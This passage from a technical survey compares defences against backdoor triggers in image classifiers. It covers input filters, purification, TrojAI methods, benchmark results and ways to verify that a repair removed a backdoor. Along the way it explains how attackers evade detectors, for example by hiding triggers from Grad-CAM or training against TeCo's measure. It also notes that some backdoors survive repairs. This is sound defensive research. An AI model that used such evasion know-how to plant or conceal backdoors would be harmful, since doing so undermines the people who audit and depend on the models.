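SentiNet relies on the trigger being small, in one piece and reusable. In tests, partly transparent patches larger than about 35% of the image size could avoid detection while still fooling the network 90% of the time. SentiNet also misses a trigger that works on only one image, because the trigger stops working when SentiNet pastes it onto others.

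Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduce TeCo in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*. The method makes weaker assumptions about the trigger and needs only the predicted label, not probabilities, weights or clean images. It applies 15 kinds of damage to each input, such as added noise, at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the level at which the label first changes, or 6 if it never does. For a clean image, these levels tend to be similar. A trigger may withstand every level of one kind of damage but fail at the lowest level of another, so the levels for a triggered image are more spread out.

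Suppose four kinds of damage change a clean image's label at levels 3, 3, 4 and 3, which have a standard deviation of 0.43. For a triggered image, the levels might be 1, 2, 6 and 6, which have a standard deviation of 2.28. TeCo flags an input if this standard deviation exceeds a threshold.

The table gives ROC-AUC values for distinguishing triggered inputs from clean ones on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network. The frequency detector is a separate classifier that checks images for unnatural fine detail without using the suspect model. SSBA adds a different faint pattern to each image.

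| Trigger | STRIP | Frequency detector | TeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Blended | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| LF (faint, smooth pattern) | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Input-aware | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| WaNet | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| LIRA | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| SSBA | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

TeCo is the only one of the three detectors that never fails badly here, so it is a sensible choice for a defender who knows nothing about the trigger. But one of the other two did better on five of the seven triggers. A defender who could rule out a warping trigger would have reason to prefer the frequency detector.

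STRIP scored 0.79 against the BadNets patch, much worse than Gao and colleagues' own results suggest. The network may explain part of the gap, since on a large vision transformer STRIP scored 0.99 against the same attack and 0.94 against the input-aware attack. TeCo's scores also varied with the network, falling to 0.68 against the BadNets patch on a small transformer.

These figures also don't account for the difficulty of choosing a threshold. With a single threshold of 1 for all attacks and networks, TeCo classified about 79% of inputs correctly. An attacker who controls training can also penalise the differences that TeCo measures. For BadNets, this ruined either the model's accuracy or the attack. For SSBA on CIFAR-10, it lowered TeCo's ROC-AUC to 0.59 while the attack still succeeded 92% of the time, although the same method barely worked on two other datasets.

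### Cleaning inputs before classification

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) removes the suspicious region of an image and fills in the gap. In the paper's example, a backdoored network classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign because of a flower sticker. Grad-CAM highlights the sticker, Februus replaces it with a grey box, and an image generator fills the box based on the rest of the sign, so the network receives an image of an ordinary stop sign.

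Repainting the removed region matters because leaving it blank can lower accuracy by up to ten percentage points. The defender trains the generator to restore randomly covered parts of clean images, which requires many images but no labels. The defender also decides in advance how much of an image Februus may remove. Doan and colleagues chose the largest region that kept the loss of accuracy on their test images below two percentage points.

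The ASR was 100% in all four of their main tests before cleaning:

| Task | ASR after | Recovery accuracy | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25% | 90.1% | 90.8% | 90.2% |
| German traffic signs | 0% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 95.1% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 0.12% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 95.6% |
| Faces | 0% | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.8% |

On both sets of traffic signs, the network did better on triggered images than on clean ones after Februus had processed both. This is probably because a clean sign has no sticker to remove, so Februus cuts out the part of the sign that most influenced the network's prediction.

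Februus relies on the trigger being local and dominating the prediction. When a sticky note covered a quarter of the sign, the ASR after cleaning was only 1.9%, but recovery accuracy fell to 80.6% because the generator had to fill in too much of the image. Februus still worked when the trigger was split into two pieces. A trigger that worked on only 50 of 170 people in the face network was harder to remove, with an ASR of 15.2% after cleaning. A warp or colour filter has no separate region for Februus to cut out.

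Attackers can try to hide the trigger from Grad-CAM during training, which also threatens SentiNet. When Doan and colleagues tried this, strong hiding lowered both clean accuracy and the attack success rate. The network's average confidence also dropped below 20%, which would look suspicious.

Blurring requires no search for the trigger. In TrojAI, as Reese and colleagues describe, a team from Boston University smoothed each image with a Gaussian blur, on the assumption that triggers consist mainly of fine, high-frequency detail. The team also tried removing this detail directly. A Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to sharp edges. With a mask $m$ that keeps only the broad ones, the cleaned image is

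$$x' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(m \odot \mathcal{F}(x)\big).$$

Blurring should work well against fine noise but do little against the smooth LF pattern or a sepia filter, whose colour shift is the same across broad areas. Even a yellow sticker may remain as a blurred yellow spot. Stronger blurring removes more of the trigger but also more of the picture, and *SemPurify* (2026) lists lost image quality as a common problem with such transformations.

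In generative purification, the defender damages the image enough to break the trigger, then has an image generator redraw it to restore the lost content. *SemPurify* gives a text-to-image model tags and other information about the picture's content so that the redrawn version shows the same things. *ODPure* (2026) extends the approach to object detectors and does not need access to their weights.

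Purification works only if the damage breaks the trigger and the generator doesn't redraw it. A bold patch can fail both conditions. *BadToken* (2025), which attacks models that describe images, found that purified pictures largely kept the features that activate the backdoor, particularly for patch triggers. Some faint triggers also survive. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), purifying the data with a diffusion model (a generator that turns noise into an image step by step) lowered the attack success rate from 98% to 78% on CIFAR-10 and to 82% on faces. A defender therefore can't predict from the trigger's visibility alone whether purification will work.

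### Does knowing the trigger type improve a filter?

Peraton, a company in the TrojAI programme, developed two input-rejection methods, DUBIOUS and DBMAP. Both alter clean inputs in many ways and record statistics of the model's outputs, such as its logits, to establish a range of normal responses. They then alter each new input in the same ways and reject it if the model's responses fall too far outside that range.

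The approach works with any architecture and any kind of data. But Reese and colleagues report that it detected triggered inputs more accurately when they made assumptions about the trigger, for instance that it was an Instagram filter and not a polygon. A defender who has identified the trigger type can choose alterations that affect such a trigger differently from ordinary image content. Reese and colleagues don't quantify the gain in accuracy, so their result supports identifying the trigger but doesn't show how much effort that is worth. They also don't compare the gain with the loss from assuming the wrong type.

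SRI International, another TrojAI team, trained a network to recognize the signs of a trigger. Its method, Permutation Symmetric Meta Analysis (PSMA), uses the suspect model's activations for the new input and for up to 300 reference images. One version determines whether to reject the input, and the other calculates corrected activations, from which the model should produce the right label. Neither permanently edits the model. The result doesn't depend on the order of the neurons or reference images, which helps PSMA learn from a small number of backdoored models.

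SRI trained PSMA on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with patch backdoors, using up to 20 clean and 20 triggered images per model. The table shows PSMA's results in a later TrojAI mitigation round. Fidelity combines the fall in attack success rate (ASR) with the share of clean accuracy kept.

| Method | ASR after | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
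|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The text of the TrojAI report gives 0.94 for the last score instead of 0.97, and the other columns support the lower figure. If half the models had backdoors, and accuracy and ASR were close to 100% before mitigation, the Fidelity for activation correction would be

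$$\frac{(1-0.07)\times 0.96 + 0.98}{2} \approx 0.94.$$

The same calculation gives 0.52 and 0.79 for the other two methods, exactly as in the table.

Either figure is far above the score for pruning, which also cut the accuracy of clean models to about half. But this was a simple form of pruning, so the comparison doesn't show that PSMA would beat ANP or a good retraining method. PSMA also had a large collection of backdoored models for a similar task, which few defenders have. All of its training examples had patch triggers, so it learned to recognize the effects of those triggers inside a network, and its score is little evidence of how well it would work against warps or colour filters.

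PSMA depends less on its reference images. In a separate test, it made the correct rejection decision 81% of the time with one reference image and 90% with 300. With 300 images from the right domain, activation correction left an attack success rate of 18% and clean accuracy of 97%. With 300 from a different domain, the attack success rate was 29% and clean accuracy was about 90%. When five of the 300 right-domain images carried triggers, the attack success rate rose to 26% but clean accuracy stayed at 97%.

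### Delay, blocked inputs and a backdoor that remains

Repairing a model takes time once, while filtering adds time to every input. The times below were measured on different hardware and tasks, so only the large differences are informative.

| Method | What the defender needs | Added work per image |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Class probabilities, clean images | About 6 ms with ten blends |
| TeCo | Predicted labels | Up to 75 extra classifications |
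| SentiNet | Weights, clean images | About 2.5 s |
| Februus | Weights, many unlabelled images | 6–30 ms |
| *ODPure* | An image generator | About 15 s |

Doan and colleagues cite 100 ms as an acceptable delay for self-driving cars. Februus meets that limit, while SentiNet and *ODPure* are far too slow. *BDFirewall* cut purification to 20 steps and ran up to 294 times faster than an earlier diffusion method, but classification still took about 30 times as long with it as without it. A faster sampling method saved more time but lowered recovery accuracy.

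False alarms can be a bigger problem than delay. Suppose a service receives a million images a day, of which 100 carry a trigger, and its filter rejects 1% of clean images. It will block about 10,000 clean images a day, and at least 99% of the images it blocks will be harmless. If the model has no backdoor, the filter blocks these images without preventing any backdoor attack. For video, the defender can reduce errors by combining several frames. In a test with a printed adversarial patch, SentiNet passed 90% of clean frames and caught 94% of attacked ones, and a majority vote over ten frames gave the right result for both videos.

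Cleaning avoids blocking inputs, but it alters every image, including those without a trigger. On the German traffic signs, Februus lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points, a larger drop than many repairs cause when the defender has plenty of data.

Filtering also leaves the backdoor in the model, so anyone who copies the model without the filter, or fine-tunes it for another product, may inherit the backdoor. Attackers can change their triggers while the filter stays the same. Abbasi and colleagues warn that input-aware triggers and triggers that withstand image transformations can get past such defences.

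A filter is therefore most useful as a temporary measure, and it can help with the permanent fix. Reese and colleagues suggest putting a rejection method that takes little compute in front of the model, then using the rejected inputs offline to correct the model. Some of those inputs will carry the attacker's real trigger, which a defender can otherwise only estimate. Most will be false alarms, so someone has to sort them, perhaps starting with the lowest entropies if the filter is STRIP. BEAGLE needs only about ten captured images to reconstruct a trigger.

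## Which mitigation works best against which trigger?

Most results so far come from researchers who tested their own method against attacks and networks they chose. An independent benchmark compares many methods on the same backdoored networks, so a defender can check whether the best method changes with the trigger.

### The largest comparison

Dunnett and colleagues used eight attacks to plant backdoors in networks of four convolutional architectures. They used three datasets (CIFAR-10, the German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet) and poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images. They tried 16 mitigation methods with 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, repeating each test with ten random draws of those images. They ran 122,236 experiments in total.

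Fine-Pruning and plain fine-tuning, both from 2018, were the baselines. None of the newer pruning methods beat Fine-Pruning's median results, and AWN and RNP, which were meant to improve on ANP, did worse than ANP. Among the retraining methods, only FT-SAM and SAU beat plain fine-tuning both at stopping attacks and at restoring correct labels. Both had a lower median ASR, and their results varied less across settings. FST, which resets the last layer, stopped attacks slightly better than plain fine-tuning but restored fewer correct labels. NAD and PBE did about as well as plain fine-tuning, while i-BAU did worse at stopping attacks, restoring correct labels and preserving clean accuracy.

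FT-SAM and SAU reduce clean accuracy more than plain fine-tuning does, but the size of the loss depends partly on the network. Xu and colleagues found that several retraining methods move networks towards a typical accuracy, regardless of their starting accuracy. Their clean CIFAR-10 networks differed by up to 3.1 points at first, but all ended near 93.5% after fine-tuning, NAD or FT-SAM, and near 91.4% after SAU. A well-trained network therefore loses two to three points with SAU, while one whose training stopped too early loses almost nothing. Published comparisons can understate a method's effect on clean accuracy if the networks tested had low accuracy to begin with.

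### Results by trigger

Blended and SSBA, which both spread a faint pattern over the image, were the hardest triggers to mitigate in Dunnett and colleagues' benchmark. Most methods left a higher median ASR on these two attacks than on the others, and their results varied more.

A method's ranking can change greatly with the trigger. BNP prunes neurons whose activations on clean images don't match the statistics that batch normalisation stored during training. It did well against BPP, an attack that reduces the number of colours in an image, but did worst against Blended of the eight methods that Dunnett and colleagues compared in detail. A likely reason, as with ANP, is that Blended's faint picture shifts many neurons slightly.

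FT-SAM and SAU were steadier, but FT-SAM did less well on Blended and SSBA, and SAU did less well on SSBA and WaNet. A defender therefore has some reason to prefer SAU if they suspect a blended image and FT-SAM if they suspect a warp. Of the eight methods, only these two had steady results on the BadNets patch, which is surprising because it is the oldest and simplest trigger.

Most methods removed dynamic triggers better than static ones, so a trigger that is hard to detect is not necessarily hard to remove. Neural Cleanse failed to detect WaNet, but plain fine-tuning removed it in Zhu, Wei and colleagues' tests. The same fine-tuning barely weakened Blended, although DeBackdoor separated Blended models perfectly from clean ones.

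It is less clear that dynamic backdoors are easier to remove because their triggers change. The reason may instead be how the attacker trains the model, since three of the four dynamic attacks (WaNet, BPP and the input-aware attack) require control of the training. The fourth, SSBA, only poisons the data, as do all four static attacks, and it was one of the two hardest to remove.

Measurements in *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) partly support this explanation. A backdoor that breaks when the network's weights change slightly should be easy to remove by retraining. The paper estimated how steeply the loss on triggered images rises under such changes. The rise can be very steep for WaNet and the input-aware attack, and it was gentle for TrojanNN, LF and a stripe pattern. The rise was also steep for the BadNets patch, which most methods removed in the paper's tests. SSBA doesn't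 fit the explanation, because its rise was steep but it was hard to remove.

Dunnett and colleagues also checked whether methods work better when their assumptions match the trigger. Several methods search for a substitute trigger while limiting its size. Neural Cleanse penalises the $\ell_1$ norm of its mask, which favours changing a few pixels strongly, as a patch does. Others, including i-BAU and SAU, limit the $\ell_2$ norm, which allows slight changes to many pixels, as in a blended picture. Neural Cleanse had no clear advantage on patches, and the $\ell_2$ methods still performed poorly against Blended and SSBA. The evidence on patches is limited because Neural Cleanse was the only method in the benchmark that used the $\ell_1$ norm, and Dunnett and colleagues ran it only on CIFAR-10.

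### Clean data, architecture and dataset

Dunnett and colleagues report that the number of clean images, the type of attack and the dataset had the largest effects on the results. They didn't calculate how much of the variation each factor explains, so their benchmark can't show that the trigger matters more than the number of clean images or the dataset.

With fewer clean images, FT-SAM, NAD and PBE lost much more clean accuracy and restored fewer correct labels. SAU degraded less, and the pruning methods ANP and BNP kept most of the network's accuracy. A defender with only two images per class may therefore do better with pruning than with FT-SAM, whatever the trigger.

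SAU's results barely changed across the four architectures. FT-SAM's median results were also fairly stable, but the type of its worst failures depended on the architecture. Where it seldom seriously reduced clean accuracy, it more often left the backdoor in place, and vice versa.

Most methods restored fewer labels as the number of classes grew from 10 in CIFAR-10 to 43 in the traffic signs and 200 in Tiny ImageNet. Wu and colleagues found the same order. But their defenders had 5% of the training images, or 250 per class on CIFAR-10 and 25 per class on Tiny ImageNet, so a shortage of data could explain part of the decline. Dunnett and colleagues used the same number of images per class for every dataset and still found a decline, so the difficulty of the task itself seems to make recovery harder.

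The two benchmarks give different results for the effect of the poisoning rate. Dunnett and colleagues found that it made little difference to most methods, though FT-SAM did worse at low rates. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the ASR after fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD or Neural Cleanse first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. In one clean-label attack, the network classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly before the repair at a 5% poisoning rate, but only 92% at a 10% rate. Fine-tuning therefore had more mistakes to correct at the higher rate and changed the weights more. A defender who receives only the finished network won't know the poisoning rate, but a network that makes many errors on clean images is a better candidate for plain fine-tuning.

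### Where other benchmarks agree and disagree

Dunnett and colleagues built their experiments on an earlier version of BackdoorBench, a public toolkit. Wu and colleagues have since updated it to contain 20 attacks and 32 defences. They report 11,492 combinations of attack, defence and setting across four datasets and four architectures, including one vision transformer. A journal version, *BackdoorBench* (2025), appeared in August.

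The update ranks defences by their defence effectiveness rate (DER):

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0,\Delta_{\text{acc}}) + 1}{2},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ are the falls in ASR and clean accuracy. If a repair cuts the ASR from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 92% to 88%, the DER is $(0.90-0.04+1)/2 = 0.93$. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, so even a useless method looks half effective.

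Most defences scored high on BadNets and low on Blended, and the Blended scores were low on all four datasets. The Blended results agree with those of Dunnett and colleagues, but the two teams share much of their code, so the agreement is not fully independent. On BadNets, the update reports better results than Dunnett and colleagues do. The larger supply of clean images on CIFAR-10 may partly explain the difference.

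NAD's results on Blended vary widely. After the repair, the attack's ASR was 55% in Zhu, Wei and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, but only 7.9% in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), which also reports 8.9% for BadNets, 10.4% for WaNet and 10.4% for the input-aware attack. With ten classes, an ASR near 10% could mean that the backdoor was completely removed, if the researchers counted images that already belonged to the target class. Different NAD settings may explain the gap between the two Blended results. Wu and colleagues found that NAD reduced Blended's ASR only when the distillation penalty was strong, and that too strong a penalty severely reduced clean accuracy. A defender who can't measure the ASR will struggle to find the right strength.

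Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested defences on tasks of very different difficulty. In more than 3,000 experiments, they used the handwritten digits of MNIST, the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The importance of the trigger changed from one dataset to the next:

- On MNIST, it hardly mattered whether the trigger was BadNets, Blended or WaNet. NAD and PDB, a method that acts during training, left ASRs of about 10–18% and kept clean accuracy above 92%.
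- On CIFAR-100, the trigger was decisive. NAD and PDB cut the ASR to 1% or less for patches and added patterns. The clean-label attack Narcissus was much harder. Two methods stopped it only by reducing clean accuracy to below 10%, and the best compromise left an ASR of 22% and a clean accuracy of 53%.
- On ImageNet-1K, the size of the task mattered more than the trigger. NAD and i-BAU ruined the networks' accuracy. Only Meta-Sift worked, with an ASR below 1% for BadNets, Blended and WaNet and an average clean accuracy of 71%.

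Meta-Sift picks clean images out of the dataset before training, so it can't help a defender who has downloaded a finished model. Abad and colleagues also used every method's default settings, which they say probably underestimates several of them. Their results are still a warning about how researchers usually test defences. Of the 183 defence papers they surveyed, over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet-1K.

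FT-SAM has a similar problem on larger images. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that FT-SAM's default settings reduced clean accuracy to 46.5% on a 200-class version of ImageNet, so the researchers had to shorten the training to 25 epochs. Although FT-SAM was consistent in Dunnett and colleagues' benchmark, the same settings may not work on a larger task.

### A comparison on ImageNet

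*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares five repairs on ImageNet networks. Repairs that need data used 1% of the training set, or about 13 images per class. The table gives the ASR after each repair on ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18. Refool is an attack that adds a faint reflection to the image, and OTBR is a repair that merges the suspect network with a pruned copy of itself. The last two rows are for DAR, the researchers' own attack.

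| Trigger | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | SAU | CLP | OTBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.7% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Blended | 99.9% | 99.5% | 65.2% | 87.9% | 99.1% |
| Refool | 92.3% | 48.5% | 37.1% | 87.2% | 98.4% |
| WaNet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 90.8% |
| DAR, corner patch | 35.2% | 43.6% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| DAR, broad pattern | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |

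The results for Blended and WaNet agree with the 2024 benchmark. Blended was again very hard to remove, and WaNet was easy for every method except OTBR. Fine-Pruning was again one of the best methods. It removed both BadNets and WaNet and kept clean accuracy above 70%, whereas plain fine-tuning removed BadNets but cut clean accuracy from 76.5% to 52.5%.

SAU's result on BadNets contradicts the earlier evidence that the method works consistently. Its developers reported that it completely removed the same kind of trigger on Tiny ImageNet. The two tests used different images, networks and amounts of clean data, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

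The figures for CLP warrant some caution. Reported clean accuracy for the network with the corner-patch version of DAR rose from 73.1% to 78.4% after CLP pruned it, exceeding even the 76.7% of an unattacked network. Removing channels without any training would not normally have this effect.

DAR uses a pattern that already occurs in many clean images, such as a common appearance of the bottom-right corner or a broad arrangement of light and dark. The attacker gives the target label to the training images that contain the pattern, without changing their pixels. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker then imposes the pattern on another image. Like a semantic trigger, the pattern can occur in ordinary clean images, but it isn't a semantic trigger in the usual sense because it needn't be an object that a person would notice.

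A repair that works even on Blended fails against triggers with this property. Lee and colleagues trained a new ResNet-18 to imitate each backdoored ResNet-50 on clean images. The ASR in the new network was 0.1% for BadNets, Blended and WaNet and 0.8% for Refool, because the clean images did not elicit the old network's response to those triggers, so the new network did not learn it. For both versions of DAR, the ASR stayed above 96%.

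Distilling a new network in this way needs a lot of clean data, about as much as training from scratch in these tests. The new networks reached about 70–71% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for a ResNet-18 trained without the suspect model. A defender with a full set of labelled images would therefore lose only about a point of accuracy by ignoring the suspect model.

The outcome for DAR also depended on the size of the network. After plain fine-tuning, the broad pattern still worked on 99.8% of images in ResNet-50 but on only 3.0% in ResNet-18. Fine-tuning also reduced ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 68.2% to 54.7%.

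### What is it worth to know the trigger?

The ImageNet results make it possible to estimate how much a defender would gain from identifying the trigger. Suppose that BadNets, Blended, Refool and WaNet are equally likely. A defender who always uses Fine-Pruning, the best single method on average, leaves a mean ASR of 37.0%. A defender who recognises each trigger and chooses the best method for it leaves 25.6%. The same calculation for the six triggers in Zhu, Wei and colleagues' table for CIFAR-10 gives a much smaller gain:

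| Policy | CIFAR-10, six triggers | ImageNet, four triggers |
|---|---|---|
| One method for every trigger | 2.8% (FT-SAM) | 37.0% (Fine-Pruning) |
| Best method for each trigger | 2.1% | 25.6% |

On CIFAR-10, with 250 clean images per class, using one good method for every trigger worked nearly as well as choosing the best method for each. On ImageNet, with about 13 clean images per class, matching the method to the trigger mattered more. The difference could come from the amount of data, the size of the task or the set of methods, since plain fine-tuning was the only method included in both tests.

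Misidentifying the trigger can cancel the gain from matching the mitigation to it. In the ImageNet table, SAU works best against Blended and Refool, and Fine-Pruning works best against BadNets and WaNet. If the defender always chose the wrong one of these two methods, the mean ASR would be 61.9%. If errors are equally likely for every trigger, choosing by trigger gives a higher mean ASR than always using Fine-Pruning once more than about 31% of identifications are wrong. This estimate is optimistic because it uses methods chosen after seeing their results and ignores differences in clean accuracy.

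It also treats each figure as exact, although repeating a test can give a different result. When Abad and colleagues ran one test ten times with a BadNets trigger on CIFAR-100, the ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences. A difference of a few points in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

For some tasks, the trigger may matter less than the attacker's goal. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested two repairs against five types of trigger on models that locate objects in pictures. For attacks that change an object's label, the ASR was similar for all five types. It varied more for attacks that make an object disappear, but stayed below 50% in every case.

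The defender knows the architecture, the number of classes and the number of clean images before any scan, but can only estimate the trigger. It therefore makes sense to use the known facts first to rule out unsuitable methods, such as NAD with its default settings on ImageNet, and then use the estimated trigger to choose among the rest.

### Matches that rest on assumptions

Benchmarks cover only some types of trigger, so a defender may have to choose a method by what it assumes about the trigger. Abbasi and colleagues match defences to five types of trigger on this basis, using earlier papers rather than new measurements. For patches, they list methods that look for a small region, such as SentiNet, Neural Cleanse and Februus. For blended triggers, they list methods that examine image frequencies or internal features, clean the inputs, or limit the influence of each training image.

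Defences recommended for a type of trigger don't always work well against it in tests. Abbasi and colleagues list STRIP among the defences for triggers that transform the image, but in the TeCo paper's tests, STRIP detected WaNet inputs less accurately than random guessing. Abbasi and colleagues also recommend PBE for triggers that differ from image to image, because it creates a separate adversarial change for each image. In Dunnett and colleagues' benchmark, PBE stopped attacks about as well as plain fine-tuning but reduced accuracy on clean images more.

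They also suggest Trap-and-Replace for such triggers. This method concentrates the backdoor in a small part of the network during training, then replaces that part. When Abad and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100, the attack success rate after mitigation averaged about 7% on one convolutional architecture and about 51% on a vision transformer.

Mitigations for semantic triggers have the least evidence. None of these benchmarks uses an object, such as a pair of glasses, as the trigger. Abbasi and colleagues suggest methods that separate the real causes of a label from features that merely occur with it. One of these, CBD, trains one network to learn the misleading features and a second to avoid them. Abad and colleagues tested CBD against other triggers. On CIFAR-100 networks without a backdoor, clean accuracy averaged only 44% with CBD, compared with about 82% with BadExpert, which screens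 inputs instead.

A more practical option for a finished model is to fine-tune it on correctly labeled images that contain the suspected object. If purple sunglasses make a face recognition model name the wrong person, the defender can use photos of other people wearing them. Abbasi and colleagues describe a similar idea, CleanerCLIP, which generates plausible altered examples to break the link between a trigger and its target. Fine-tuning on the suspected object depends on identifying it correctly, which entrants in Casper and colleagues' competition did not always do.

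Colour filters are also missing from the large benchmarks. The evidence on them comes mainly from Gu, Javidi and colleagues' tests of the Gotham filter. In those tests, only NAD left a lower ASR than FT-SAM, but NAD ruined the network's accuracy.

The recommendations below are for a defender who has the model's weights and at least a few dozen clean images per class. With ten or fewer images per class, ANP or Fine-Pruning is usually a safer start than FT-SAM. "Measured" means researchers tested the recommended method on that type of trigger, and "assumed" means the recommendation is based only on how the method works.

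| Detected property | First choice | Fallback | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local static patch | FT-SAM, or Fine-Pruning on tasks the size of ImageNet | Unlearn the recovered trigger | Measured, strong: several benchmarks, though SAU's results conflict |
| Global blend | SAU | Replace the model | Measured, moderate on small tasks and weak on ImageNet, where 65% of attacks still succeeded |
| Warp | Fine-Pruning or plain fine-tuning | FT-SAM | Measured, strong for WaNet; untested for other warps |
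| Colour filter | FT-SAM | Replace the model | Measured, weak: mainly one study of one filter |
| Input-dependent | FT-SAM | NAD | Measured, moderate: good results on the input-aware attack, worse on SSBA |
| Semantic | Fine-tune on correctly labelled images of the suspected object | Replace the model | Assumed: no shared benchmark |
| Unknown | FT-SAM, with shorter training on large images | Fine-Pruning | Measured, moderate on small tasks and weak on ImageNet and transformers |

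## How can a defender check that a mitigation worked?

Most attack success rates (ASRs) in published comparisons come from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves and so could test the repaired network with the real trigger. A defender without triggered images has to test with a recovered trigger, which can make the network predict the target class without resembling the attacker's trigger.

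Suppose that a defender repairs the traffic-sign network by unlearning a recovered patch, with these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, recovered trigger | 97% | 2% |
| ASR, real trigger | 95% | 40% |
| Clean accuracy | 92% | 91% |

The defender can't see the middle row. Fidelity is 0.97 when calculated with the recovered trigger, but 0.57 with the real one. Testing on more images doesn't help, because even if 1,000 images make the 2% accurate to within about a point, it is still the ASR for the recovered trigger, not the real one. An ASR of 40% is enough for an attacker who can try more than once. If successes are independent, stickers on five stop signs have a $1-0.6^5 \approx 92\%$ chance of fooling the car at least once.

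*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested a repair on a model that retrieves documents. The researchers planted a second backdoor and trained it away, reducing its success rate from 100% to 0%, but the original backdoor kept working.

### Checks that don't need the real trigger

The defender can scan the repaired model again, preferably with a detector other than the one that recovered the trigger, because the repair trained the network to resist what that detector found. A clean result is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, because the repair may have only weakened it and detectors can miss weak backdoors. MM-BD missed nine of ten backdoors that had an ASR of 11%. Reese and colleagues ran TrojAI detectors on language models whose backdoors had been too weak for the challenge. In a question-answering round, the median drop in ROC-AUC was below 0.05. In a later round with larger models, four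 detectors had scored 1.00 on strong backdoors, but the worst of the four fell to roughly random guessing on a dozen weak ones. These backdoors were weak from the start, so detection results may differ for a repaired model.

Testing a family of triggers is stricter than testing one. To build the family, the defender can move, resize, recolour and fade the recovered patch, and rerun trigger inversion from new starting points. The defender should keep some of these triggers out of the repair, so that the test shows whether the network has also learned to ignore triggers it wasn't trained on. The highest ASR in the family matters more than the average, because an attacker needs only one trigger that works.

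*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* shows why variants of a trigger can still work after a mitigation has stopped the original. The researchers subtracted the average features of clean images from those of triggered images to find the direction in which the trigger moves an image inside the network. Moving the features of clean images 60% of the way raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to 90%. Many changes to an image can push its features in this direction. On CIFAR-10, NAD had reduced the success rate of the original triggers to the level of guessing, but changes optimised for each image, using this direction as a guide, still worked on 63–85% of images.

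Optimised changes can also fool a network that never had a backdoor, and the paper does not report a matching search on clean networks. A defender who runs such a test should therefore also run it on a clean network of the same kind, and treat only the difference in results as a sign of a surviving backdoor.

The search also has to aim at the suspected target class. Searching for changes that caused any error rarely made backdoored networks predict that class. For one WaNet network, only about 1% of the altered images were classified as the target, although a search aimed at the target succeeded every time. A repaired network may therefore still have its backdoor even if its errors don't favour the suspected class.

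Recovery accuracy can reveal damage that the ASR does not measure. Suppose a variant of the patch has an ASR of 2%, but recovery accuracy is only 60% and clean accuracy is 91%. If a random patch of the same size in the same place gives 88%, covering part of the sign accounts for 3 points of the loss and the pattern itself accounts for the other 28.

Monitoring inputs after deployment may eventually supply the real trigger, among the images that an input filter flags or that the model assigns to the suspected target class. Captured triggers allow a direct test of the repaired model, but a small sample proves little. If none of $n$ independent triggered images reaches the target class, the 95% upper limit on the ASR is

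$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

The figure is 26% for ten images and 3% for 100. Monitoring also starts only once the model is in use, so it suits a photo app better than a car.

### Backdoors that survive a low attack success rate

A backdoor can survive a repair even when the ASR on the real trigger is low. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired networks with ANP, i-BAU, FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF, using four attacks, three image datasets and three convolutional architectures. They then trained the repaired networks briefly on a small set of images that included a few poisoned ones. A clean network learns little of the backdoor from so few examples, so its quick return suggests that the repair left much of it in place. Networks repaired with ANP and FST regained average ASRs of about 82% and 85%.

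By contrast, unlearning the real trigger in ResNet-18 networks trained with 5% poisoned data reduced the average ASR to 1.3%, and it was only 2.2% after the retraining. Unlearning the triggers that BTI-DBF recovered did not protect the networks as well.

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored network, $W_0$, with those of the repaired one, $W_1$:

$$W(t)=(1-t)W_0+tW_1.$$

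The mixture is the repaired network at $t=1$ and the backdoored one at $t=0$. With the ordinary repairs, the ASR rose above 20% once more than half of the mixture came from the backdoored network. With the real-trigger repair, the ASR stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored network made up more than 80% of the mixture. The ordinary repairs had stopped as soon as the trigger failed, at a point where a little training could restore the backdoor.

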